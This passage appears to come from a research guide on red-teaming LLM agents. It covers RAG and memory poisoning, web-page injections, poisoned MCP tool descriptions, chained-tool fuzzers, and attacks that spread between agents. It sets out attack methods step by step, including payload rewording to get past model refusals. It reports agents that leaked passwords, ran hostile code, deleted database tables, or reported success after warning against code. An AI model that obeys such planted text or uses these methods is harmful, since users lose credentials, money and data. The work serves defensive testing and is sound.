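The two conditions come from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker wants a chosen false answer to a chosen question and plants false information instead of an instruction, so the second condition is that the model bases its answer on that information. To meet it, GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, and the software checks that a model gives this answer when it reads the passage alone. This took fewer than three queries on average. To meet the first condition, the software puts the question itself in front of the passage, which makes the planted text closely resemble the question.

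Zou and colleagues tried to make a model give false answers to 100 questions by planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question, and PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The rates on two larger collections were 99% and 91%. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's answer as a string. Human readers mostly agreed with these results, but they lowered the rate for GPT-4 from 97% to 92%.

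The comparison with other attacks on the Wikipedia collection shows why both conditions matter. The middle column gives the average share of the five retrieved texts that came from the attacker.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
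| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first two attacks filled nearly every place in the results but almost never changed the answer. The false passage alone succeeded more often than one might expect from its share of the results, because one persuasive text among the five can be enough to change the answer.

The test favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question. Five planted texts can also fill all five places for retrieved texts, leaving the model with no genuine document to contradict them. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses the same three collections but retrieves ten texts, so genuine documents are more likely to appear beside the planted ones.

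### More realistic collections

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that guarantee retrieval, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the hostile one. The £4,800 transfer test also guarantees retrieval. This is reasonable because the employee wants a summary of every unread email, but the test can't show what would happen if the assistant had to search thousands of old messages.

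Chang and colleagues used 11 standard collections from search research, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and allowed the attacker one planted item. Ordinary hostile text was never retrieved for a natural question. They added a short prefix, sometimes only ten tokens long, to improve retrieval, which rose to nearly 100% across eight embedding models. Their program samples random prefixes, uses the embedding service to measure how close each resulting text is to the target question, and makes the tokens in the best prefixes more likely in the next round. The method needs no access to the embedding model's weights and cost as little as US$0.21 per question.

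They also tested a complete attack, in which a user asked an agent system based on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic. One planted email made the system send out the user's login keys in over 80% of trials. The prefix is specific to one question, so an outsider has to guess what the user will ask. EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025, meant that a hostile email could leak data from a real product.

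In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a question an attacker needs to know to get planted documents retrieved. They tested retrieval alone, using 623 questions on two scientific collections and five planted documents per question. On 162 longer questions, documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, about 40% of the usable words in the question, the rate was 89.5%. An attacker who can guess a question's subject may therefore not need its exact wording.

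Planted documents can also push genuine ones out of the search results. In one collection, when the attacker knew the full question, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten results fell from 66.3% to 54.7%. The assistant could then give a worse answer even if it ignored every hostile instruction, so the tester should record which genuine documents disappear.

The two studies differ on how much it helps to repeat the question in the planted text. Chang and colleagues found that it helped only modestly, whereas Sung and colleagues got such documents into the top ten for at least 98.8% of questions with a modern embedding model. Sung and colleagues' attacker had five documents instead of one, and their collections held only 3,633 and 5,183 documents. A company should therefore test on a full-size copy of its own collection.

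The search method also affects whether planted documents are retrieved. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes an attack that works only if two planted documents are retrieved together. A search by embeddings returned both in 38% of trials, while hybrid searches, which also match keywords, never did. But Sung and colleagues also used a hybrid search, and it retrieved their documents because they contained the question's own words. Hybrid search seems to help against text that matches a question's meaning but not its words, and an attacker can respond by adding those words.

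Newer models still follow instructions in many of the documents they receive. *Semantic Chameleon* tested 15 attack scenarios, and the attack succeeded in 7 of them on GPT-5.3 and 14 on Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to estimate a precise success rate, but the gap between the two models is large.

For each question, the tester should save the list of retrieved documents, the position of the planted one, the answer and the tool calls. The tester should also run the question without the planted document, because the model may give a wrong answer anyway. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) recommends keeping four matched answers per question instead of a single success rate. These show whether a defence prevented a wrong answer, introduced a new one or changed answers on clean documents. For the office assistant, the tester could get the four answers by running each question with and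 without the planted document, with the defence on and off in each case.

### Memory

An agent with long-term memory saves notes or records of past tasks and looks up relevant ones when it starts a new task. Memory poisoning adds a condition to the two for retrieval, because the agent must first save the hostile record. If $W$ is that event,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(W) \times P(R \mid W) \times P(O \mid W, R)$$

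If the assistant saves a false account number 90% of the time, finds it again in half of the relevant sessions and then uses it 40% of the time, the attack succeeds in 18% of cases.

AgentPoison, an attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can already write records into the agent's memory. The attacker optimises a short trigger phrase so that a request containing it retrieves those records. An honest employee is unlikely to type that phrase by chance, and Chang and colleagues list such triggers among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier tests.

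MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), needs no direct access to the memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory other users share, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker asks a question about the victim's subject and adds some reasoning that links it to a different subject.
2. The agent writes out this link in its own reasoning and saves the exchange as an example for later tasks.
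3. The attacker repeats the question with less of the added text each time, until the agent produces the link without it.
4. The victim later asks a similar question, and the agent retrieves the saved example and follows its reasoning.

In a company where employees share one assistant, a hostile colleague could use this method to teach it to answer questions about one supplier with another supplier's bank details. The saved record would contain an ordinary question and the assistant's own reasoning, so a filter for suspicious outside text would have little to detect.

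Chu reports an injection success rate of 98.2% for MINJA, which corresponds to $P(W)$ in the formula. This rate does not measure how often a later user would be harmed, because the agent must still retrieve the record and act on it.

A test that ends with the first session can measure only $P(W)$. The tester would count an attack as failed if no money moved that day, even if the notes now contained a false account number. The following test of the office assistant covers all the conditions.

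| Stage | What happens | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| First session | An outsider's email claims that a supplier has a new account number, and the employee asks for a summary of the mail | Whether the assistant saved the claim, and in what words |
| Interval | The tester ends the session, deletes the email and runs several unrelated tasks | Whether the note survives or changes |
| Later session | The employee asks the assistant to have the supplier's invoice paid | Whether the assistant retrieved the note, what it told the payment agent, and the ledger |
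| Control | The tester repeats the later session with a clean memory | Whether the wrong number appears anyway |

Deleting the email ensures that the false number can reach the later session only through memory. The tester restores the saved copy of the office only after the whole sequence, because a reset between the sessions, which is good practice in most other tests, would erase the attack.

Few researchers test agents this way. Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, but it did find six papers on memory attacks of this kind, up from three before its last update. One of them shows that planted records can redirect what an agent does in other tasks. Chu alone classified the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain. U-Fuzz makes it easier to try many versions of a memory, but a test that starts from an already altered memory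 doesn't show whether an outsider could have put the record there.

### Web pages: feedback from a hidden link

An agent may read a web page because a search returned it or because the user has it open. Cohen's fuzzer, published in October 2025, runs inside the browser and applies the usual fuzzing loop to whole pages. It opens a test page in a new tab and asks the AI assistant to process the page, which contains a link that a person can't see and an instruction to click it. If the assistant clicks the link, the browser records the attack as successful.

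After each test, the fuzzer gives a language model the result, the assistant's reply and details such as console messages. The model then writes a new page. If the assistant ignored an instruction in a comment, the next page might split the instruction across several parts of the page or present it as accessibility guidance. The fuzzer starts from 248 templates and uses 30% of its tests to explore templates at random.

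In a demonstration with 100 tests per attacking model, the fuzzer succeeded 5 times with Llama 3.1, 8 times with Llama 3.3 and 15 times with a more advanced model. The target was a simplified assistant built for the demonstration, and Cohen calls the data illustrative. Cohen also states in the abstract that commercial AI browsers fail in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round, but labels those figures a projection in the table, so they are not evidence about any real browser.

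A click is a clear sign that the injection worked, but the test needs a control page with the same link and no instruction, in case the assistant clicks on everything. The test also misses attacks that need no click, such as one that puts a false warning in the assistant's summary.

### MUZZLE: finding the place to attack

Cohen's fuzzer controls the whole page. An outsider like the one in WASP can write in only a few places, and the agent may never read some of them. *MUZZLE*, a 2026 system for testing web agents, finds suitable places by watching the agent work:

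1. It runs the user's task without an attack and records every exchange between the agent and its model.
2. A language model lists the page elements that the agent encountered and ranks them by visibility to the agent, the rights an attacker needs to write there, and the space for text.
3. The system also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to learn which steps it takes.
4. It puts a placeholder in the best-ranked element and runs the user's task again, to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input.
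5. An attacking model writes injections for that position, and the system tries them on the model at that single step.
6. A promising injection goes into the website for a complete run.
7. If the run fails, the system checks whether the injection reached the model. If it did, the wording needs to change. If it did not, the system moves to the next element.

The last step distinguishes injections that never reached the agent from those the agent resisted. On a code-hosting site, the system generally used comments rather than issue titles, which are too short for a full injection. On a forum, new posts were soon lost among the others, and replies worked better.

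One small experiment tested the injection's location and wording separately, with five runs for each combination and no retries. Injections placed in randomly chosen elements or always in the issue title failed with every wording. Injections in ranked elements also failed when they used a bare instruction or a standard template. The agent completed the attacker's goal only when an optimised injection was placed in a ranked element, and then in two of the five runs.

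The table combines the results of the main experiments. BrowserUse and Agent-E are two open-source web agents.

| Agent and model | Site | Runs | Agent adopted the attacker's goal | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse, GPT-4o | Code hosting | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Agent-E, GPT-4o | Code hosting | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| BrowserUse, GPT-4o | Forum | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| BrowserUse, GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
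| BrowserUse, Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| BrowserUse, GPT-4o | Classified adverts | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| BrowserUse, GPT-4o | From one site to another | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 44, the number of new attacks the paper claims. These are successful runs out of 100, and they cover only ten different goals. On the forum, GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal more often than GPT-4.1 but completed it less often, because it sometimes returned to the user's task partway through.

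One attack on the forum presented a fake login page as a verification step for the user's task. GPT-4o submitted the user's password there in four of five runs, although it tended not to leak credentials when an injection requested them directly. In another attack, text on the adverts site made the agent log in to a separate database and delete a table of orders, which a test monitoring only the adverts site would have missed.

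MUZZLE describes the attacker as black-box, but its search is grey-box, because it reads all traffic between the agent and its model. An outsider could prepare the attack on a private copy of the agent and would then need only an ordinary account on the target site. The agents had no dedicated defences against injection and used models that are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products. In *Conartist* (2026), other researchers adapt the method as a baseline for agents that operate a whole computer, with at most three attempts per case and three candidate places for the injection.

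## How are third-party tools and chains of tools tested?

A hostile web page or document can only give an agent text, but a third-party tool also runs code, often with access to the user's accounts. The vendor writes the tool's description, controls what the tool returns and can change either later. Even an honest vendor's code may contain bugs.

### How an agent gets its tools

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The tool's provider runs an MCP server. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) explains that the agent's software (the client) asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and a specification of the arguments it accepts. The client shows some of this to the user once, in an approval dialog,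 and from then on adds all of it to the model's input on every turn.

Skills from public marketplaces, like those Zhang and colleagues rewrote for OpenClaw, also combine a description with a program, so a tester can run the same four tests on a skill as on an MCP server.

| Hostile position | How the tester simulates it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Adds a tool with a poisoned description beside the genuine ones, then makes an ordinary request | The agent follows the hidden instruction, often by calling a genuine tool |
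| Returned data | Makes a copy of the calendar return an invitation or error message that contains an injection | The agent carries out the injection task, such as cancelling meetings |
| Later change | Approves a harmless tool, changes its description or code, then repeats the request | The client accepts the new version without asking, and harm follows |
| Software flaw | Gets hostile arguments to the tool, directly or through the agent | A harmless probe runs where no outside text should run |

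### Poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 353 genuine tools on 45 MCP servers. Each case combines a normal user request with one poisoned tool. The poisoned tool never has to run, because its description contains instructions for the agent to misuse a genuine tool on the same server.

The descriptions work in three ways. Some belong to a tool that the user's request calls for, such as a clock, and tell the agent to take another action first. Others are presented as a background check and set a rule for all file operations. The third kind makes the agent change an argument in a genuine call, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder for the agent to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted.

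For each case, the researchers put the poisoned description in the model's instructions along with the server's genuine tools, then gave it the user's request. They recorded which tools the model called and with what arguments. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to perform the attacker's action. The success rate excludes invalid outputs and counts attempted calls rather than completed harm.

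Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The rate was 72.8% for o1-mini, 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. They tested this most directly on Qwen3, whose reasoning mode they could switch on and off.

| Qwen3 model | Success rate with reasoning | Success rate without reasoning |
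|---|---|---|
| 8B | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14B | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32B | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235B | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning made models of every size much more vulnerable, but model size had no consistent effect. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion about reasoning but only weakly supports the one about size.

The agents rarely recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent ignored the description, but in 18.9% of failures the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but a tester should record it separately, since running an untrusted tool can also be harmful.

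Attack samples written for tool outputs don't work as tests of tool descriptions. InjecAgent's attacks succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases on Qwen3-8B when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. An injection in an output is usually the newest text the model has read, whereas a description is one of many and may have nothing to do with the current request. Wang and colleagues found that an effective malicious description states when to act, what to do and why the action is necessary, but InjecAgent's attacks state only what to do.

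All the models in MCPTox are now old. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested newer ones on WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to an agent. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured how often each agent called a malicious tool. Of the five attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, the newer models' average rate was lower than the older models' for three and the same for two, but results varied widely between models. One attack never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 but worked 72% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in 50% of runs, compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models aren't reliably safer, so a company should test descriptions on the exact model it uses.

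Two further attacks required only that the malicious tool be present. The newer models called it in 94% and 100% of runs on average, about as often as the older ones. Better judgement about wording evidently gives little protection when the weakness is in how the protocol offers tools.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a client by listing a poisoned server in its configuration file alongside ordinary ones, such as a server that reads local files. The tester of the office assistant could add a fake weather tool in the same way, ask the assistant for the morning's mail and check whether any message goes to the wrong address.

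*MCPGuard* (2025) describes tool shadowing, in which a malicious server registers a tool under the same name as a genuine one, and the client may call the malicious tool instead. To test for this, the tester registers tools with the same name on two servers and checks the log to see which server received the call.

### Returned data

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injections in tool outputs, and their methods also apply to third-party tools. A hostile vendor controls every field that its tool returns, so the tester should also put injections in fields that outsiders can't fill, such as a status code.

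Error messages are also returned data, and Rashidi lists them among the places where a server can put hostile text. A test that covers only successful calls will miss them. The tester can make the copy of the calendar reject a request and put the injection in the error message. An agent may be especially likely to follow such text, because it normally uses error messages to decide what to do next.

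### Changes after approval

In a "rug pull" attack, a provider alters a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. The tool keeps the same name and version number, so nothing obvious triggers a new approval request.

MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed. Rashidi points out that this notice only tells the client to fetch the new list and doesn't require it to consult the user. He tested eight ways of delivering hostile text through a server, and the protocol didn't require a new approval for any of them, even when a definition changed after approval. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries, which suggests that the gap is in the protocol. His test didn't include a language model, so it shows that the changed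 text reaches the model's input but not how often a model would follow it. A client can also be stricter than the protocol requires.

The tester of the office assistant should make two kinds of change to the copy of the calendar tool. First, the tester approves the tool, changes its description, reconnects and checks whether a new approval dialog appears. Then the tester restores the description and changes only what the tool does, for example by having it send a copy of every meeting to another address. A client that compares descriptions would catch the first change but miss the second, because it cannot inspect the code running on the server. The second change would appear in the log of outgoing requests.

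### Dangerous code behind a tool

The fourth position does not require a malicious vendor. A sink is a point in a program where untrusted text can do damage, such as a function that runs system commands, executes code or queries a database. Rashidi lists several disclosed flaws of this type in MCP software. In ios-simulator-mcp, a tool for controlling a simulated iPhone, a prompt-injected model could pass unchecked text to the command line. In mcp-remote, a hostile server could run commands on the user's computer through its response during login, even if the model made no mistake.

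Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, present AgentFuzz, a grey-box fuzzer that looks for sinks that a user can reach by typing a request to the agent. It works as follows:

1. It finds the sinks in the agent's source code and traces backwards through the functions that call them.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them.
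3. The fuzzer runs the request, records which functions ran and scores the result.
4. It selects the best request and either rewords it, so that the agent chooses the right tool, or changes the data in it to satisfy a condition in the code.
5. Once a request reaches the sink, the fuzzer puts a harmless probe in the data and checks whether the probe arrives there.

With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, the score in step 3 is

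$$F = 0.5\,S + \frac{0.5}{x} - 0.2\,n_s - 0.1\,n_c$$

Here $S$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target, and $x$ is the distance in the code to the sink. The fuzzer has already selected this request $n_s$ times and its chain of functions $n_c$ times, and the last two terms stop it from repeating itself. The score depends mostly on the model's rating, since a perfect match adds 5 points and a distance of 1 adds 0.5.

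The full program found 34 flaws. It found 27 when it used distance without the rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random. Distance in the code was therefore barely better by itself than random choice, which fits the earlier argument that code coverage reveals little about an agent.

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents with 828 sinks. It found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and a manual review found no false positives. LLMSmith, an earlier program that only analyses the code, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz raises few false alarms because it reports a flaw only after a probe has reached the sink. A similar fuzzer, AgentDoS, looks for requests that exhaust an agent's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

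The researchers reviewed 83 of the sinks where AgentFuzz had found nothing, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws across all such sinks, though an estimate based on one case is very rough. In the missed flaw, the agent stored hostile text from one message and used it unsafely while handling the next, but AgentFuzz tests only one request at a time.

### Why tools that pass alone can fail together

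Suppose the company gives the office assistant two more tools. One saves email attachments in the shared documents, and the other updates the supplier database from a spreadsheet. An attacker emails a spreadsheet with a false account number for a supplier, and the assistant saves it. A week later, the employee asks the assistant to update the supplier records. The second tool copies the false number into the database, and the payment agent sends the supplier's next payment to the attacker.

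Each tool would pass a test on its own. The first saves the file correctly and changes nothing else. The second updates the right rows, and its tester would have no reason to distrust spreadsheets from the company's own folder. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) calls attacks like this "parasitic tool chains", in which every tool is legitimate and the harm comes from combining them.

The second tool might also build its database command by pasting in the supplier's name, in which case a carefully written name could change the command. A tester could find this bug by giving the tool a hostile spreadsheet directly, but might not think to try this without knowing that outsiders can get files into the folder.

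As in the memory test, the tester keeps the saved file between the two requests, then checks the database. As a control, the tester repeats the sequence without the outsider's email.

### ChainFuzzer step by step

An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools and far more longer sequences, so nobody can test them all. *ChainFuzzer*, published in March 2026, narrows the search by starting from the most dangerous operations:

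1. The program scans the code of every tool for five kinds of sink, which run commands, execute code, make network requests, fill in templates or query databases. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect what reaches the sink.
2. It works backwards and links two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, or if one stores something that the other can read. The spreadsheet in the office creates a link of the second type.
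3. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.
4. A language model writes a request for each remaining chain, and the agent runs it.
5. If the agent departs from the chain, the model compares the log of tool calls with the intended order and looks for the cause, such as a file that the agent never created. It then edits only that part of the request. The program accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
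6. The program adds a payload, the hostile text meant for the sink. The payload goes into the user's message or into outside content that an early tool reads.
7. If the model blocks the payload, the program changes the payload's form and leaves the request alone.
8. A check designed for that kind of sink decides whether the attack worked.

Without the repairs in step 5, a tester would often record a safe result for a chain that never ran, because agents rarely follow a chain at the first request. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the initial requests and in 95% after the repairs.

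The checks in step 8 vary in strictness. For a database, the payload has to reach the query and have a visible effect, such as extra rows. For a network request, the tool has to contact an internal address or one the tester has set aside. For a system command, text influenced by the payload only has to reach the function that runs commands. This is weaker evidence, since some agents are supposed to run commands for their users. System commands account for 121 of the vulnerabilities, the largest group.

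### What ChainFuzzer found

The experiment covered 20 popular open-source agents, all using GPT-5.1, with 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer identified 199 tools with a reachable sink, extracted 2,388 candidate chains and produced stable requests for 2,213 of them. It reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. The run took 68 hours.

| Version of the program | Vulnerabilities found |
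|---|---|
| Full ChainFuzzer | 365 |
| Without chain extraction | 63 |
| Without repair of requests | 96 |
| Without changes to the payload | 132 |

The second row is the paper's only comparison with testing tools one at a time. It shows how much the program depends on chains, but a fuzzer designed for single tools might find more than 63.

*ChainFuzzer* gives no false-positive rate for the 365 vulnerabilities and doesn't report that developers confirmed them. Its manual check covered the sample of 200 chains, of which 183 (91.5%) were correct at every link. A correct link means that data can pass between the tools. This is necessary for a vulnerability but doesn't prove that one exists. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 75 open-source repositories for similar flaws. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

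The 365 vulnerabilities also end in at most 199 tools, so many share a final tool, and repairing that tool could remove several of them. Attacks by outsiders matter most for the office, but only 140 of the vulnerabilities came from outside content, and the other 225 need a hostile user.

On 100 vulnerabilities that the program had already confirmed, the original payloads worked in 18.2% of trials and the altered ones in 88.6%. The flaws were still in the code when the model refused, so a tester who stops at the first refusal would miss most of them.

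### ChainFuzzer and AgentFuzz compared

AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer both start from a sink and work backwards. AgentFuzz follows calls between functions and looks for a single user request that reaches the sink. ChainFuzzer follows data between tools and also covers text from web pages, files and databases.

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | The user's request | The user's request or outside content |
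| Model behind the tested agents | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 34 in 14 of 20 agents | 365 in 19 of 20 agents |
| Manual check | All 34 were real | 183 of 200 sampled chains were correct |

ChainFuzzer's total is about ten times AgentFuzz's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Thirteen agents appear in both experiments, though probably in different versions, and nobody has run both programs on the same code. The programs may also count vulnerabilities differently, since ChainFuzzer reports 63 that need only one tool, nearly twice AgentFuzz's total. ChainFuzzer covers more of the routes by which hostile text can reach a sink, but AgentFuzz gives stronger evidence for each finding.

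### Model flaws and software flaws

To find out what needs repair, the tester can replay the final tool call without the model. If a supplier's name still makes the database run an extra command, the fault is in the tool's code. Developers can fix it with known methods that work whatever the model does, such as parameterised queries, fixed commands with checked arguments or a list of permitted addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that a calculator tool should use a function that only does arithmetic instead of one that executes any code.

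If the employee could properly have made the replayed call, such as a transfer of £4,800, the tool's code doesn't need fixing. The fault is that the model followed a stranger's instructions. All of MCPTox's cases are like this, because the harmful action uses a genuine tool in a normal way. Developers can retrain the model, screen descriptions before the model reads them or ask the employee to confirm, but none of these is as dependable as a parameterised query.

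The false account number in the spreadsheet also looks legitimate on replay. *ChainFuzzer* recommends that software record where each value came from, so that a sensitive tool can reject values from outside. Failing to catch unannounced changes to a tool is a fault in the client, which could store a fingerprint of the approved definition and ask for approval again when the definition changes. The fingerprint would not detect new code on the vendor's server.

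Developers sometimes try to fix a software flaw by instructing the model. Liu and colleagues found agents whose only protection was an instruction to reject dangerous requests, where a check in the code would have worked. They exploited all 34 flaws in their study, 14 of which required extra wording to get past the model or its instructions.

After a repair, the tester runs the same attacks again. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) runs attacks on a tool server before and after hardening and reports the difference in success rate. For a software flaw, the tester can also read the changed code to confirm that the attack route is closed. If a model was retrained, the tester also needs to try attacks with new wording.

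## How are messages between agents tested?

An agent that resists a hostile email may obey the same request when another agent sends it, as the payment agent in our office might if the assistant relayed it. A hostile message can also pass through several agents before it does harm, so a tester needs to follow it from agent to agent as well as check the ledger at the end.

### Four routes to the payment agent

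| How the hostile message arrives | Tester's setup | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent sends it | Hijacks the assistant with an email, or replaces the assistant's instructions to test the payment agent alone | What the assistant sends, and whether the payment agent obeys |
| An intermediary alters it in transit | Puts a program between the two agents that can read and change their messages | Each message before and after the change, and whether the payment agent rejects it |
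| An outsider forges the sender's identity | Contacts the payment agent in the assistant's name, without the assistant's key or password | Whether the software accepts the sender, and what the payment agent does next |
| An honest agent passes on content it has read | Puts a false claim in an email and leaves the assistant's instructions alone | Whether the assistant repeats the claim, and whether it names the source |

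A hijacked assistant following an attacker's instructions may send the payment agent almost the same words as an honest assistant that, in doing its normal job, accurately repeats a false claim from an email. Training the assistant to ignore injected instructions should help against hijacking, but it won't stop the assistant from reporting what an email claims.

For every route, the tester keeps three counts: how many agents received the hostile content, how many changed their behaviour because of it, and how many harmful actions followed. In a system of six agents, the message might reach five, change the behaviour of three and cause one harmful transfer. The tester can count the agents reached by putting a harmless code word beside the hostile text and searching each model's input for it. An agent that rewrites the message may drop the code word, so a person should also read some of the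 messages. The log should link each message to the one that prompted it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure is hard to contain unless someone can tell which agent, message and step caused it.

### A hijacked agent passes the attack on

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether one hostile document could take over a whole chain of agents. The text in the document tells an agent to drop its task, assigns different jobs to agents with different tools, leaves a space for stolen data, and tells each agent to copy the whole text into its output. The next agent reads the copy and, if the attack works again, does the same.

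Data theft requires at least three hijacked agents. One reads the document, another adds customer records, and a third writes code that sends the records to the attacker. For scams, malicious links and false content, the last agent has to show the user the attacker's message without copying the hostile text, so the user doesn't notice the attack.

Lee and Tiwari ran the attack on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user requests that involved emails, PDF files or web pages. As a control, they used a simpler injection that doesn't copy itself and contains only a request for the first agent to pass on a single instruction. They also compared a version in which every agent saw the full message history with one in which each saw only part of it.

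With full histories, for every goal except data theft, the self-copying text succeeded about 14% more often than the control on GPT-4o and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. In data theft, it did better than the control with three agents but worse with more, probably because each agent had to copy a long text correctly and also do its part of the theft. With partial histories, the self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often, and the control struggled to hijack more than two agents.

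GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at both resisting the attack and carrying it out. Attacks on GPT-4o failed most often because the model ignored them. This accounted for 66% of its failed self-copying attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy or did nothing, so its apparent resistance was partly due to incompetence. The same problem arises with Command R+ in AgentDojo.

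Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, later tried a simpler attack on a group chat of agents based on Llama 3 8B. In one case an agent revealed a secret, but the two other agents did not repeat it. The researchers ran each test only three to five times, and the attack text did not copy itself, so the result is weak evidence about Prompt Infection.

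### An honest agent passes on a false error

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the reports that agents send each other about their progress. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and decides which agent acts next. It depends on these reports, particularly when something has gone wrong. The attack works as follows:

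1. The user asks the system to open a file or web page.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads files or pages.
3. The content imitates an error message, which claims that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program.
4. The reading agent reports the error.
5. The orchestrator treats it as an ordinary obstacle and has another agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

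The reading agent's only error is to accept the file's claim as true. In our office example, an attachment might claim that an invoice will open only after the payment agent has confirmed a new account number, and the assistant might request that confirmation in order to open the invoice.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building such systems, using three error messages and two wordings of the user's request. They ran each combination ten times, so each figure in the table covers 60 runs. In this version, a web page directs the system to a hostile file. Magentic-One and Selector use an orchestrator, whereas Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order.

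| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give a range of 45–64% for these web attacks, which is too low for AutoGen. Averaging each row of the table gives about 49% to 77%, and the averages they print for AutoGen match those from a separate test with local files.

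To test attacks safely, the researchers changed the agent that executes code so that it stopped just before running the hostile program and wrote a unique string to a file. An attack counted as successful only if that string appeared. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to judge the logs, but it missed far too many successful attacks.

When a user asked directly for the same harmful action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash never refused, and carried it out in 37% and 41% of runs. Three published injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. GPT-4o therefore looked safe in both of the usual tests, yet it ran the program in response to a false error. Triedman and colleagues also report that Lee and Tiwari's self-copying text succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-4o. This is compatible with the low rate for the templates, because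 the attacks used different wording and mostly had different goals, but it shows that the measured success rate depends heavily on which injection a tester picks.

Refusals by individual agents did not protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to be run.

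### An intermediary alters the message

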